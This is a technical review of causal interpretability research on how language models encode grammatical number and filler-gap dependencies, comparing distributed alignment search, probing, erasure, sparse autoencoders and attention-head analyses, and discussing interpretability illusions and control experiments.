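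Arora and colleagues train DAS with an objective that keeps rewarding larger effects, so it favours directions that produce them. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the effect of the whole activation instead, most of the excess over that effect disappeared. They also rebuilt the comparison in six small models, three from outside the Pythia family (GPT-2, SmolLM2 and Qwen2.5). In each model, DAS scored about twice as high as the whole activation on the typical task. However, at the positions where DAS did best, the whole activation also had close to its largest effect. This suggests that DAS mainly overstates how strong the effect is, and is much less misleading about where in the sentence the information is.

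### Limits and later uses

Arora and colleagues point out that their results cover only English and models trained on the same data in the same order. They also tested only variables with two values, and only methods that look for a single linear direction.

Later studies of filler-gap dependencies address the first two limits. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* uses templates and counterfactual pairs in several languages, with two control tasks instead of one: random labels and out-of-distribution labels. Desai and Nair use BabyLM data, about 100 million tokens, roughly what a child has heard by age 12.

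*MIB* (2025) is a more general benchmark that looks beyond single directions. It tests methods for locating variables on other kinds of task, including two-digit addition. DAS again came first, which the paper calls unsurprising because DAS was the only method tested that learns its features with supervision from the causal model. Selecting individual entries of the activation was a strong baseline, and features from sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a larger set of mostly inactive features, did no better. In a follow-up competition, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), methods that included non-linear steps improved substantially on earlier results. This could mean that some variables do not lie along straight directions, but a higher score isn't enough to show this, because a more flexible method can also more easily create an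 effect itself.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, used CausalGym's tasks to test a method that needs no training or source sentence. The method calculates which change to the activation would most increase the score of *are* relative to *is*, then moves the activation a few steps in that direction. They ran it on Pythia-70M and on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model larger than any in the original study. Instead of ODDS, they measured whether the target property changes and whether unrelated properties stay the same. They call the second measure selectivity too, but it involves no control task, so their figures are not comparable with those above.

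Their method had the best combined score, but this is weak evidence about how the models represent number. At the last layer, the direction it uses is just the difference between the output weights for *are* and *is*. That direction is the same for every sentence, and it would change the verb even in a model that had not computed the subject's number.

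## When a successful intervention does not show that the model uses the variable

Studies that locate a grammatical variable in a subspace rely on an argument like this:

1. Swapping activations along a direction makes the model answer as it would for the source sentence.
2. A swap can do this only if the model stores the grammatical variable along that direction and uses it to choose the next word.
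3. Therefore the model stores the variable there and uses it.

ODDS and interchange intervention accuracy measure the first premise directly, and it is true for many constructions. The second premise is less certain. DAS searches for a direction that makes the swap work, so a successful swap is partly a result of that search.

### Effects in untrained models

A language model with random weights knows no grammar, so a swap that works in such a model does not show that it uses a grammatical variable. According to Arora and colleagues, *Interpretability at Scale* found that a variant of DAS had substantial effects in a randomly initialised model, and also in a trained model when irrelevant words replaced the right answers. Arora and colleagues ran DAS on snapshots of Pythia-1B from across training, for *any* after *no* and for a gap after a preposition. It had an effect in every snapshot, including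 the one from before training.

A likely reason is that even random weights pass on information. The inputs *No athlete* and *The athlete* differ, and untrained attention heads copy a little information from every earlier word, so the activations at later words differ too. Changing those activations changes the output probabilities in some arbitrary way. DAS needs only a direction that separates the two sentences' activations and happens to favour the right word. With 2,048 numbers to adjust, it can often find one. An effect early in training is therefore evidence that the model has begun to learn the construction only if it clearly exceeds the effect before training.

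Researchers usually address this with a metric such as selectivity, which subtracts the effect DAS can produce even when the model doesn't use the variable. In CausalGym, the DAS score is much smaller after this subtraction but still positive.

Controls with arbitrary words can test different things. Arora and colleagues train a new direction to produce *dog* and *give*. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* instead measures how the direction trained on the real words affects the arbitrary ones. That test is easier to pass, because even if DAS had forced the model to prefer *are* to *is*, there would be no particular reason to expect the same direction to make it prefer *give* to *dog*. Passing shows that the direction is specific to certain words, but not that the model was already using it.

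For each direction, *Causal Drawbridges* trains a second one on the same sentence pairs, using the same answer words but exchanging them. The second direction is trained to make the model expect an object instead of a gap when its value is swapped in from a sentence with *what*. The paper reports only the difference between the two directions' effects.

### Dormant pathways

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe one way DAS can create an effect. For example, suppose an activation has two entries. The first stores number, with 1 for singular and −1 for plural, but no later layer reads it. The output depends only on the second entry, where a positive value favours *is* and a negative value favours *are*. The second entry is 0 for both the singular and the plural sentence, so the model does not use number.

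Take (1, 0) as the base, (−1, 0) as the source and a = (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71):

- The base's coordinate along a is 0.71 and the source's is −0.71.
- The difference is −1.41, and −1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (−1, −1).
- The new activation is (1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1).

The model now favours *are*, as it would if it used number. But swapping the whole activation would have given (−1, 0), which favours neither verb. The direction a combines the two entries. Makelov and colleagues call the first causally disconnected, because it has no effect on later computation, and the second dormant, because it could change the output but normally stays the same.

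The problem is not limited to this example. Let d be the difference s − b, and let w be the weights with which the entries of the activation affect the preference for the source's word. If that effect is linear, a swap along a shifts the preference by

(d·a)(a·w)

The first factor is how much the sentences differ along a, and the second is how much moving along a changes the output. The best choice of a gives a shift of (|d||w| + d·w)/2, where |d| and |w| are the lengths of the vectors. Swapping the whole activation shifts the preference by d·w. In the example, d and w are at right angles, so d·w is 0, but the best direction still produces a shift of 1. This may also explain the effects in untrained models, where d and w are largely unrelated but neither is zero.

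It also shows why flipped labels make a good control. The largest shift towards the wrong word is (|d||w| − d·w)/2. Subtracting this from the largest shift towards the right word leaves d·w, the effect of swapping the whole activation. In the example, a swap along (1, −1)/√2 gives (0, 1) and favours *is*, so the control cancels the effect completely. In a real network the result is only approximate, because the network is nonlinear and one direction has to work for many sentence pairs.

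It is easy to find information that a model stores but barely uses. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. In harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of nesting depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67, but erasing the depth direction did not lower accuracy. Stopping a closing bracket from attending to the bracket it had to match lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. Other interventions suggested that depth still helps determine where the model attends.

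Makelov and colleagues found a dormant pathway in GPT-2 small, in a task unrelated to grammar. The model has to complete sentences like *Mary and John were at the market, and John handed some milk to*, where the right name is *Mary*. Earlier research had explained most of the mechanism. Heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) write to the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes very little.

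They trained one direction on that MLP's internal activation and another on the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured as a log ratio. A 100% reduction means the preference is gone, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the swap replaces | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
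| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 internal values, which a matrix reduces to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation cannot affect anything later. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on its component in those dimensions. Replacing the whole MLP activation even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects. Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, because the test sentences had new names, objects, places and templates. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

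Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the researchers who proposed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see these cases as facts about how networks represent information. Inputs make activations vary in many directions, and they see no reason why that variation should avoid the dimensions that later layers ignore. Makelov and colleagues partly agree, noting that in a toy network like the one above, the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" depend on the choice of axes. But they argue that in GPT-2, new axes could remove the problem only by mixing the MLP's activation with the residual stream.

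Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. Their example, a network from Makelov and colleagues' paper, turns an input x into (x, 0, x), then multiplies the entries by 0, 2 and 1 and adds them to output x. The third entry carries the signal. When the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping in the source's third entry changes the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues then remove the disconnected part of that direction, which does not affect the output. This leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this remainder gives only 1.8.

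This result occurs because the remainder has a length of about 0.45, while the swap formula requires a direction of length one. Once the remainder is rescaled to length one, the swap gives 5 again, so the good direction passes. But the bad direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because removing its disconnected part leaves the same line. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test is unreliable in this network, though not for the reason they give.

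Their point about the size of the effect is stronger. The MLP direction switched the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, against 74.8% for the residual-stream direction, and they regard 4% as a failure to find anything. A drop of about 50% in log preference can reflect a very small change in probability. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. ODDS has the same weakness. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that consistently shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

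Whatever it is called, a successful intervention on the MLP direction does not show that the model normally uses this MLP to tell the names apart, since replacing the whole MLP activation did not weaken the model's preference for the right answer. The two groups agree about the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues have further evidence. They calculated which direction the later heads are most sensitive to, and its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

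Most work on grammar uses the residual stream, where later layers at the same position cannot get the information by bypassing the swap. This lowers the risk but does not remove it. Even in the residual stream, the DAS direction had a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%), and the same is true in many CausalGym tasks. *Causal Drawbridges* also trains directions on MLP activations, so its subtraction of flipped-label effects matters most for those directions.

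### New sentences and new answers

A direction may also work only for sentences like those it was trained on. CausalGym cannot rule this out, because its test sentences share a template and vocabulary with the training sentences. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka ran a harder test on Pythia-1B with seven filler-gap constructions. They trained each direction on some of the constructions and tested it on one they had left out. One set of test sentences used the training vocabulary, and the other used entirely different words and a different template.

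The DAS scores changed sharply on the second set, while activation patching gave much the same pattern on both sets. Changing the learning rate or the number of training steps made little difference. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that DAS had probably overfitted to its training sentences.

Patching copies the whole source activation, including whatever is specific to the new words, so it has no direction that could fail to generalise. Its stable scores show that the model processes new sentences in the same places as old ones, but not that a single direction works for all sentences and that DAS missed it. The model might encode the filler along somewhat different directions for different words, in which case patching would succeed and any single direction would partly fail.

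More varied training data could help tell these explanations apart. In the GPT-2 task, Makelov and colleagues found that overfitting was a concern when they trained DAS on only a few names, but the residual-stream direction they trained on more varied data worked with new names and templates.

The results also depended on which part of the model the directions were trained on. When Kumon and Yanaka trained directions on the combined output of all heads in a layer, DAS scored below patching even with familiar vocabulary, especially in the early and middle layers. DAS alone would therefore have overstated the relative importance of the late layers. Directions for single heads agreed better with patching, although their scores still fell on the new sentences and were slightly too high in late layers. They may have agreed better because a single head's output in Pythia-1B has 256 entries instead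 of 2,048, which leaves fewer ways to fit accidental features of the training sentences.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* reports better generalisation in four multilingual models. Following a suggestion from Kumon and Yanaka's work, the paper tests trained directions on the same sentences with different answers. For example, a direction trained to switch between *is* and *are* is tested on whether it can switch between *has* and *have*. For filler-gap dependencies, the answers change from *the* and a full stop to *a* and a comma.

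For agreement, the effects held when directions from one language were tested on the new answers in other languages. The directions did significantly better there than on arbitrary words or other grammatical phenomena. For filler-gap dependencies, they also did better than on other phenomena and arbitrary words, but the difference from arbitrary words was mostly not significant. The researchers suggest that this is because the comparison included fewer languages and because they divide transfer scores by the scores within each language, which were very high and so make transfer look weaker.

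The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they change different things. In the formula (d·a)(a·w), new input sentences change d, the difference between the two activations, while new answers change w, the effect on the output. A direction could pass either test and fail the other. Wu and colleagues point out that when DAS is trained on a single pair of facts, the direction may represent only "give the source's answer". New answers are a good test for this problem, because a direction that only raises *are* above *is* should have little effect on *have* and *has*.

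The multilingual study changes the input words when it moves between languages, but its templates are close translations of one another. Its test is also easier to pass, because a direction can lose most of its effect on new material and still do significantly better than on *dog* and *give*. Kumon and Yanaka instead compare scores on new sentences with scores on familiar ones. Filler-gap dependencies are the only phenomenon that both studies test on both familiar and new material, and the multilingual study's evidence is also weaker there. The evidence that DAS finds something general is therefore stronger for agreement than for filler-gap dependencies.

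### Why the direction has to be straight

The swaps so far all use linear directions, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Researchers could transform the activation with any invertible function, swap some of the resulting coordinates and then invert the transformation. In DAS, the function is a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the function can be arbitrarily complex.

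Two of these assumptions help explain why. The first is that different inputs lead to different activations, so a flexible enough function can work like a lookup table, mapping each input's activation to the values the algorithm has for that input. The second is that every possible output has some activation that produces it, so after the swap the function can turn the new values back into an activation that gives the required answer. The function can do this regardless of how the network itself solves the task.

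The effect also appears in practice. Using non-linear functions, Sutter and colleagues reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy in randomly initialised versions of the small network that compares two pairs of objects, and 100% in randomly initialised Pythia models on the task with *Mary* and *John*. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do that task. As training progressed, simpler functions were enough for a perfect match, so the complexity needed may indicate something about what the model has learned.

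A rotation treats all activations alike, so it cannot work like a lookup table. The swap moves every base activation along the same line, by an amount that depends only on two coordinates. If singular and plural subjects do not differ consistently along that line, the swap will fail for many of them. Restricting the function to linear ones therefore makes the hypothesis falsifiable. The problems with untrained models, dormant pathways and overfitting remain, because they all occur with linear directions too.

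The restriction also has a drawback, because a model could store a variable in a way that no linear direction captures. Suppose singular subjects have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and plural ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Grammatical number then depends on whether the two entries have the same sign. Swapping the second entry turns (1, 1) into a plural activation if the source is (1, −1), but changes nothing if the source is (−1, 1). No other single direction works for every pair either, although multiplying the two entries would separate the classes.

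Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, so the case for straight directions has to come from other evidence about how models encode information. Tanyel and Ayvaz's corrected CausalGym scores provide some of that evidence for agreement and several other phenomena. Intervening on the difference in means, a single straight direction that cannot have been fitted to the model's answers, had almost the same effect as intervening on the whole activation. This result does not cover the filler-gap and NPI tasks.

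### What each control rules out

No single control addresses all these problems. One control, which follows from the two-entry example, is to swap the complement (everything except the chosen direction). If the direction carries the whole variable, this swap should leave the answer unchanged. In the example it gives (0, 1), which favours *is* as strongly as the original swap favoured *are*. The two effects cancel when the whole activation changes. Makelov and colleagues similarly describe dormant pathways as pairs of subspaces whose effects normally cancel. Their main experiments, however, compare the direction with its parts and with the whole activation instead.

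| Control | What researchers do | What a good result rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary labels | Train a direction to produce *dog* and *give*, and compare its effect with the real one | The effect comes entirely from fitting the output | The model does not use the direction, or the arbitrary words suit one context better |
| Flipped labels | Train a direction on the same pairs with the answers exchanged | DAS could have forced the opposite answer just as well | The direction works only for the training vocabulary |
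| New vocabulary | Test on sentences with words, and ideally templates, that did not occur in training | The direction depends on particular input words | A dormant pathway, which can also work for new words |
| New answers | Test an *is*/*are* direction on *has*/*have* | The direction only favours one particular output word | The direction depends on the sentence template |
| Other phenomena | Test a number direction on gender or filler-gap sentences | The direction affects predictions of every kind | The direction encodes something narrower than number |
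| Swapping the complement | Swap everything except the direction | The rest of the activation carries the variable or cancels the effect | The direction works only for the training vocabulary; a bad result may also mean that the model stores the variable twice |

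## Grammatical number: where it is encoded and whether there is one encoding

The small causal model of agreement has a single variable for number. A language model could implement this variable with one direction that works at both the subject and the verb, in every layer, and with or without attractors. It could also use a separate direction for each of these cases. DAS cannot distinguish these possibilities because it trains a new direction for every layer and position.

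A transformer could easily encode number along several directions, since an attention head can read along one direction and write along another. Suppose activations have two entries, and plural subjects have (1, 0) and singular ones (−1, 0). A head that copies number to the position where the model predicts the verb might write (0, 1) for plural and (0, −1) for singular. One direction is then enough to encode number at each position, but the two directions differ. Swapping the first entry between a singular and a plural sentence at the later position changes nothing, because it is 0 in both. To show that two positions share an encoding, researchers have to find a direction at one and test it at the other.

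### Number in single neurons

Early causal work looked for number in neurons, the individual entries of an activation. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word and updates a running state. Two "number units" largely carried number over long distances. Other units, which track sentence structure, partly controlled them. According to *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), the activity of one such structure-tracking unit followed the link between the main subject and its verb in various constructions. A unit like this could control when the number units store and release a value.

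Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used probes to study how an LSTM encodes number. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) cites that study among the early evidence that changing a model's encoding of number can affect the verb.

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons of this kind in seven transformers (five sizes of GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet). They ran each model on a sentence, set one neuron at a time to the value it has when the subject's number is reversed, and measured how much the ratio between the two verb forms' probabilities changed.

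In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the effects of the strongest neurons grew from layer to layer when the verb directly followed the subject, as in *The athlete confuses*. When even a single adverb separated them, as in *The kids gently admire*, the effects peaked at the bottom and in the upper-middle layers and fell to zero at the top. XLNet, which learns from sentences in many different word orders, showed roughly this second pattern for all sentences.

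Finlayson and colleagues attribute this difference to two mechanisms, but it could also come from where the information about number starts out. In *The athlete*, it is already at the position where the model predicts the verb, so no attention head has to move it. The model could therefore use the same encoding in both cases and need an extra step in only one of them.

They also compared the strongest 5% of neurons in each layer across sentence structures. In layer 21 of 24 in GPT-2 Medium, more grammatically similar structures shared more of these neurons, but they chose that layer because it best fitted the expected similarities. Neuron overlap is also a poor way to count encodings in a transformer, because a single direction in the residual stream would usually show up as many neurons with small effects.

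### Nouns and verbs in BERT

Lasri and colleagues tested directly whether nouns and verbs share an encoding. They trained a probe for number on BERT's activations, erased the direction it used, trained another probe on what was left, and continued until no probe could recover number. They had to erase 17 to 70 directions per layer for nouns, and 1 to 44 at the position of the hidden verb, which BERT has to fill in.

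Erasing the noun directions at the subject lowered agreement accuracy by 22 to 32 percentage points up to layer 6, by 4 points in layer 8 and not at all after that. Erasing the verb directions at the hidden verb had almost no effect up to layer 8, but lowered accuracy by 23 to 33 points in layers 10 to 12. Erasing the verb directions at the subject or the noun directions at the verb had no effect. Erasing equally many random directions never lowered accuracy by more than 6 points.

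A single probe trained on both nouns and verbs could still predict number perfectly from either, but this is not evidence that the model uses one encoding. In the two-entry example, the direction (1, 1)/√2 separates singular from plural at both positions, although number is in the first entry at one position and in the second at the other. Erasing the directions from the joint probes also lowered accuracy at the subject but had little effect at the verb.

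Words outside these two positions also carried number information. Accuracy fell by only about 10 points when the hidden verb was stopped from attending to the subject, but by up to 40 when every word was. Much of the information therefore reached the verb through other words.

Hao and Linzen reversed number in BERT instead of erasing it. They found up to eight directions b₁, b₂ and so on by the same kind of repeated probing, and changed each activation h to

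new h = h − α Σₖ (h·bₖ)bₖ

Setting α = 1 erases the coordinates along these directions, and α = 2 flips their sign. The main results use α = 5, which turns a coordinate of 1 into −4. This is a much larger change than a sign flip and may produce activations that no sentence would. Smaller values of α gave the same pattern with weaker effects.

In layer 8, applying the change at every word took BERT from 91.7% correct verbs to 84.6% incorrect ones. Applying it only at the subject left 57.5% correct. The reason lies in the sentences, some of which have a second cue to number:

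- In *The author that the teachers admire*, only *author* shows that the main subject is singular. Changing the subject alone brought accuracy close to zero in layers 0 to 6.
- In *The author that admires the teachers*, the verb *admires* also agrees with *author*. Changing the subject had no effect here, and neither did changing the subject and *admires* together.

When a sentence had a second cue to number, BERT had apparently spread information about number to still other words. In layers 10 to 12, directions found at the subject had no effect even when Hao and Linzen applied them at every word, but directions found at the hidden verb reduced accuracy to 7.6% in layer 12. This agrees with Lasri and colleagues' result. The main pattern also appeared in 25 other BERT models trained from different random starting points.

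The directions were fairly specific to number. Changing BERT's representations of words other than nouns and verbs along these directions did not make it worse at predicting those words. The same change along eight random directions increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts, about 53-fold.

Hao and Linzen took their sentences and basic procedure from Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), who altered information about relative clauses rather than number and changed agreement accuracy by at most 35 points. Hao and Linzen present their own larger effect as evidence that a linear encoding fully determines the verb, where earlier work had found only a partial influence. But information about relative clauses matters mainly because it helps BERT pick the right noun, much as the structure-tracking units do in the LSTM. Altering it should therefore have a smaller effect, which does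 not suggest that the encoding of number is only partly linear.

### One axis before the verb

BERT sees the words on both sides of the verb, while most current language models see only those before it. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, studied the last word before the verb in six models of the latter kind. The largest, Qwen2.5, has 32 billion parameters, far more than most models in this area of research. The method finds an axis in one layer as follows:

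1. Run the model on 600 openings such as *The key to the cabinets* and record the activation at the last token.
2. For each opening, calculate how a small change in each entry of the activation would affect a verb score. This score adds the model's raw scores for *are* and *were* and subtracts those for *is* and *was*.
3. Put the activations, minus their average, into a matrix H and the sensitivities from step 2 into a matrix J. A singular value decomposition of HJᵀ ranks patterns by how much the activations vary and how much this variation affects the verb.
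4. Use the top pattern, u, to compute the axis, which points along Hᵀu.

The axis is a weighted sum of real activations, so it cannot point into a dormant dimension, along which activations never vary. Unlike DAS, the method does not train the axis to make an intervention succeed, although Schiffman chose the layer where reversing the axis had the largest effect. The axis was close to the difference in means, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92. In every model, the second direction had at most a fortieth of the strength of the first.

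Schiffman then tested the axis on 600 more openings by keeping only the coordinate along it, removing that coordinate, or reflecting that coordinate about its average. The measure is AUC, the probability that an opening with a plural subject gets a higher verb score than one with a singular subject. An AUC of 1 means the ranking is perfect, 0.5 means it is at chance, and 0 means it is fully reversed.

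| Model | Layer used | Unchanged | Only the axis | Axis removed | Axis reflected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 12 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 22 of 24 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28 of 32 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 of 42 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62 of 64 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

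An AUC near 0 means that singular subjects now get higher plural-verb scores than plural subjects do, but it does not measure how often the preferred verb changed. It did change in one example, *The key next to the cabinets*, where reflection lowered the probability of *is* from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of *are* from 0.06 to 0.75, which corresponds to an ODDS of about 6.5.

Removing the axis pushed AUC well below chance. AUC would have been about 0.5 if the rest of the activation had contained nothing related to number, so something in the other directions favours the wrong verb. The attractors are a likely source, because they always have the opposite number to the subject in these openings. This would also explain why the models did better with only the axis than with their whole activation. A single axis is enough to control the verb, but it does not contain all the information about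 number at that position.

Reflecting the axis also changes verb agreement when a model writes freely. Schiffman did this whenever one of the four verb forms was a likely next word, and GPT-2 Medium continued the opening of the Declaration of Independence with *all men is created equal*. Llama wrote that *artificial intelligence have already made* progress. *Have* is not one of the four verb forms that define the axis, and Schiffman concludes that the axis encodes number in general.

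The axis may instead encode only "a plural verb comes next", which would also affect *have*. The axis had little effect in early layers, and in two of the models the best layer was the last, after which the only remaining step is to turn the activation into word probabilities. Schiffman did not test the axis at the subject, where a general number variable should also have an effect.

Schiffman also compared the six models by each opening's position along the axis. Correlations between model families ranged from 0.62 to 0.94 and remained positive after Schiffman adjusted for the number of the subject and the attractor. The models therefore order the openings similarly. Each model has its own activation space, however, so this does not mean that they share a direction.

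### Sparse features for plural

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rewrite each activation as the sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a set much larger than the number of entries in the activation. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M's word vectors and on the outputs of its attention and MLP components. They built on a study by Marks and colleagues (2025) that traces how these features affect one another, and took most of their sentence pairs from it.

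To test a feature, they copied its value from the singular version of a sentence into the plural version, or the reverse. They measured the feature's strength by how far this moved the model's preference towards the version the value came from, averaged over 367 pairs of verb forms. A strength of 1 means that the feature alone accounts for the whole difference.

In sentences such as *The men that the dog sees*, eight features of Pythia-70M's word vectors mattered, and all were high for plural nouns and low for singular ones. Giving a plural noun the lower value had an effect of strength 0.20 to 0.64, depending on the feature, while giving a singular noun the higher value had an effect of only 0.03 to 0.21. Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that the model marks plural nouns and treats singular as the default.

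A single direction is compatible with this kind of marking, because swapping the two values works equally well whether singular and plural are encoded as −1 and 1 or as 0 and 1. The unequal strengths are separate evidence for a default, but the pattern did not hold in all models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the main feature was better at making singular subjects act as plural than the reverse. Finlayson and colleagues found that GPT-2 was more confident about verbs after plural subjects, and suggested that plural verbs may be its default.

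The features also differ in meaning. One is strongest for people and occupations (*women*, *farmers*), another for objects (*lamps*, *trucks*), and a third for words about art and religion (*poems*, *saints*). Pythia-70M may therefore have several encodings of plural, each for different nouns. But the eight strengths for turning plural into singular add up to 3.6, on a scale where the whole difference between the sentences is 1, so the features must overlap or interact. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs sometimes split one feature into several. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B each had one main feature and at most two weaker ones in any set of sentences, even though their SAEs were larger.

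Tracing how these features affect later ones revealed several routes in Pythia-70M:

- If the subject is the last word before the verb, no attention head is needed to carry its number.
- Otherwise, heads can copy number straight from the subject to the last word.
- They can also copy it first to the word right after the subject, such as *that*, and from there to the last word.

These routes fit the two patterns that Finlayson and colleagues found in GPT-2. The routes partly converge, because the one without attention chooses the verb using some of the same features as the others.

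Relative clauses are harder to explain with a single encoding. After *The boys that the mother*, the next verb has to agree with *mother*, but a later one has to agree with *boys*. When the main subject is plural, Pythia-70M copies a plural feature from it onto the following words. This feature interferes with the verb for *mother*, and removing it from the last word strengthened the preference for a singular verb. Another feature tracks the number of the noun inside the clause. The same position can therefore encode the numbers of two subjects, which a single direction could not represent separately.

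Setting the second of these features to a high value at the end of *The man that the dog sees* makes a plural main verb more likely. But the feature's normal value there depends on *dog*, so the model does not use it to make the verb agree with *man*. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore require both that a feature has a strong effect when they intervene on it and that its normal values differ between sentences with singular and plural subjects.

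### One variable, several directions

The methods disagree widely about how many units or directions encode number:

| Study | Model | What encodes number | What affects the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakretz and colleagues | LSTM | Two main neurons for long distances | The method examines single neurons |
| Finlayson and colleagues | GPT-2 and others | Many neurons, partly shared between structures | The researchers keep 5% of neurons per layer |
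| Lasri and colleagues | BERT | 17 to 70 directions per layer for nouns | Erasure continues until no probe can recover number |
| Hao and Linzen | BERT | Eight directions in the main results | The researchers tried two, four and eight |
| Arora and colleagues | Pythia | One direction per layer and position | The researchers fix the number at one |
| Schiffman | Six models | One axis at the last word | The method looks for effects on one verb score |
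| Solinsky and Pakhomov | Pythia-70M | Eight features of the word vectors | SAEs can split one feature into several |

Much of this disagreement comes from the methods. A probe can still detect number long after erasure has removed everything the model uses, so Lasri and colleagues' counts are closer to an upper limit. A trained direction has the opposite bias, because it combines into one line whatever changes the verb. If plurals for people and objects had slightly different directions, DAS could produce a compromise that works for both. Training a direction on nouns for people and testing it on nouns for objects would help show whether this happens.

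One dimension is usually enough to control the number of the next verb at a given layer and position. Intervening on Schiffman's axis reverses which verb form the models prefer. In CausalGym, swapping an activation's value along one verb-number direction had about the same effect as replacing the whole activation, even when the researchers had not trained that direction on the model's answers.

There is less evidence on whether number is encoded in the same dimension everywhere, but it suggests that the dimensions differ. Two studies moved directions between the subject and the verb in BERT, and both found that the directions stopped working. The evidence is less direct for models that read only from left to right. Pythia-70M has separate features for plural nouns and for choosing plural verbs, but Solinsky and Pakhomov did not test whether a direction found at the noun also works at the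 verb.

Number can be a single variable even if the model encodes it along different directions in different places. Causal abstraction defines the variable by what happens when researchers change it, so these directions may differ as long as attention heads and MLPs convert one form into the next. Stronger evidence against a single variable comes from sentences with two subjects, where the model has to keep two numbers apart and sometimes fails to.

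## How attention heads carry number from subject to verb

To make a verb agree with its subject, a model has to store the subject's number, move it to the position where it predicts the verb, and make the matching verb form more probable there. Studies of directions describe what the model stores at each position, but not how number moves between positions. Studies of routing look for the attention heads that move it.

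The formula for an attention head covers both, since the attention weights set the path while W_V and W_O set what travels along it. Solinsky and Pakhomov use this to formulate a hypothesis about how Pythia-70M might continue *The man I saw yesterday* with *is*:

1. The vector for *man* contains a direction for "singular noun".
2. In one of the heads, W_V turns this into another direction for "singular", which may be quite unlike the original one.
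3. The same head compares *yesterday* with every earlier word. *Man* matches best because the model has marked it as a subject, so it gets a high attention weight.
4. The head copies the singular direction to *yesterday*, where W_O turns it into a direction that favours singular verbs.
5. The model's last step turns that direction into higher probabilities for *is*, *says* and *does*.

Under this hypothesis, the model encodes number along three directions in turn, which would explain why directions found at the subject stop working at the verb. It also implies that a direction can affect the verb without encoding number. For example, removing a direction that marks *man* as the subject could make the head copy from a different noun.

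### Necessity and sufficiency

Yao and colleagues measured how much each head contributes in Pythia-1B and in ten versions of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds. Their sentences put a prepositional phrase after the subject, as in *The guard near the doctors*. They used 400 sentence pairs to find the relevant components and another 192 to test them.

Their basic measure is the agreement gap G, the average of ln( p(base verb) / p(source verb) ). In Pythia-1B, G is 3.48 for base sentences, so the correct verb is typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. For source sentences it is −3.48, because the same two verbs are now the wrong one and the right one. Two scores show how far an intervention on a component changes this gap:

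necessity = (G_base − G_average) / G_base

sufficiency = (G_base − G_swapped) / (G_base − G_source)

G_average is the gap for base sentences when the researchers replace the component's activation with its average over many sentences. G_swapped is the gap when they replace it with the activation from the source sentence. Necessity is therefore the share of the preference that disappears without the component's information about the base sentence. Sufficiency compares the effect of the swap with the effect of changing the subject in the input.

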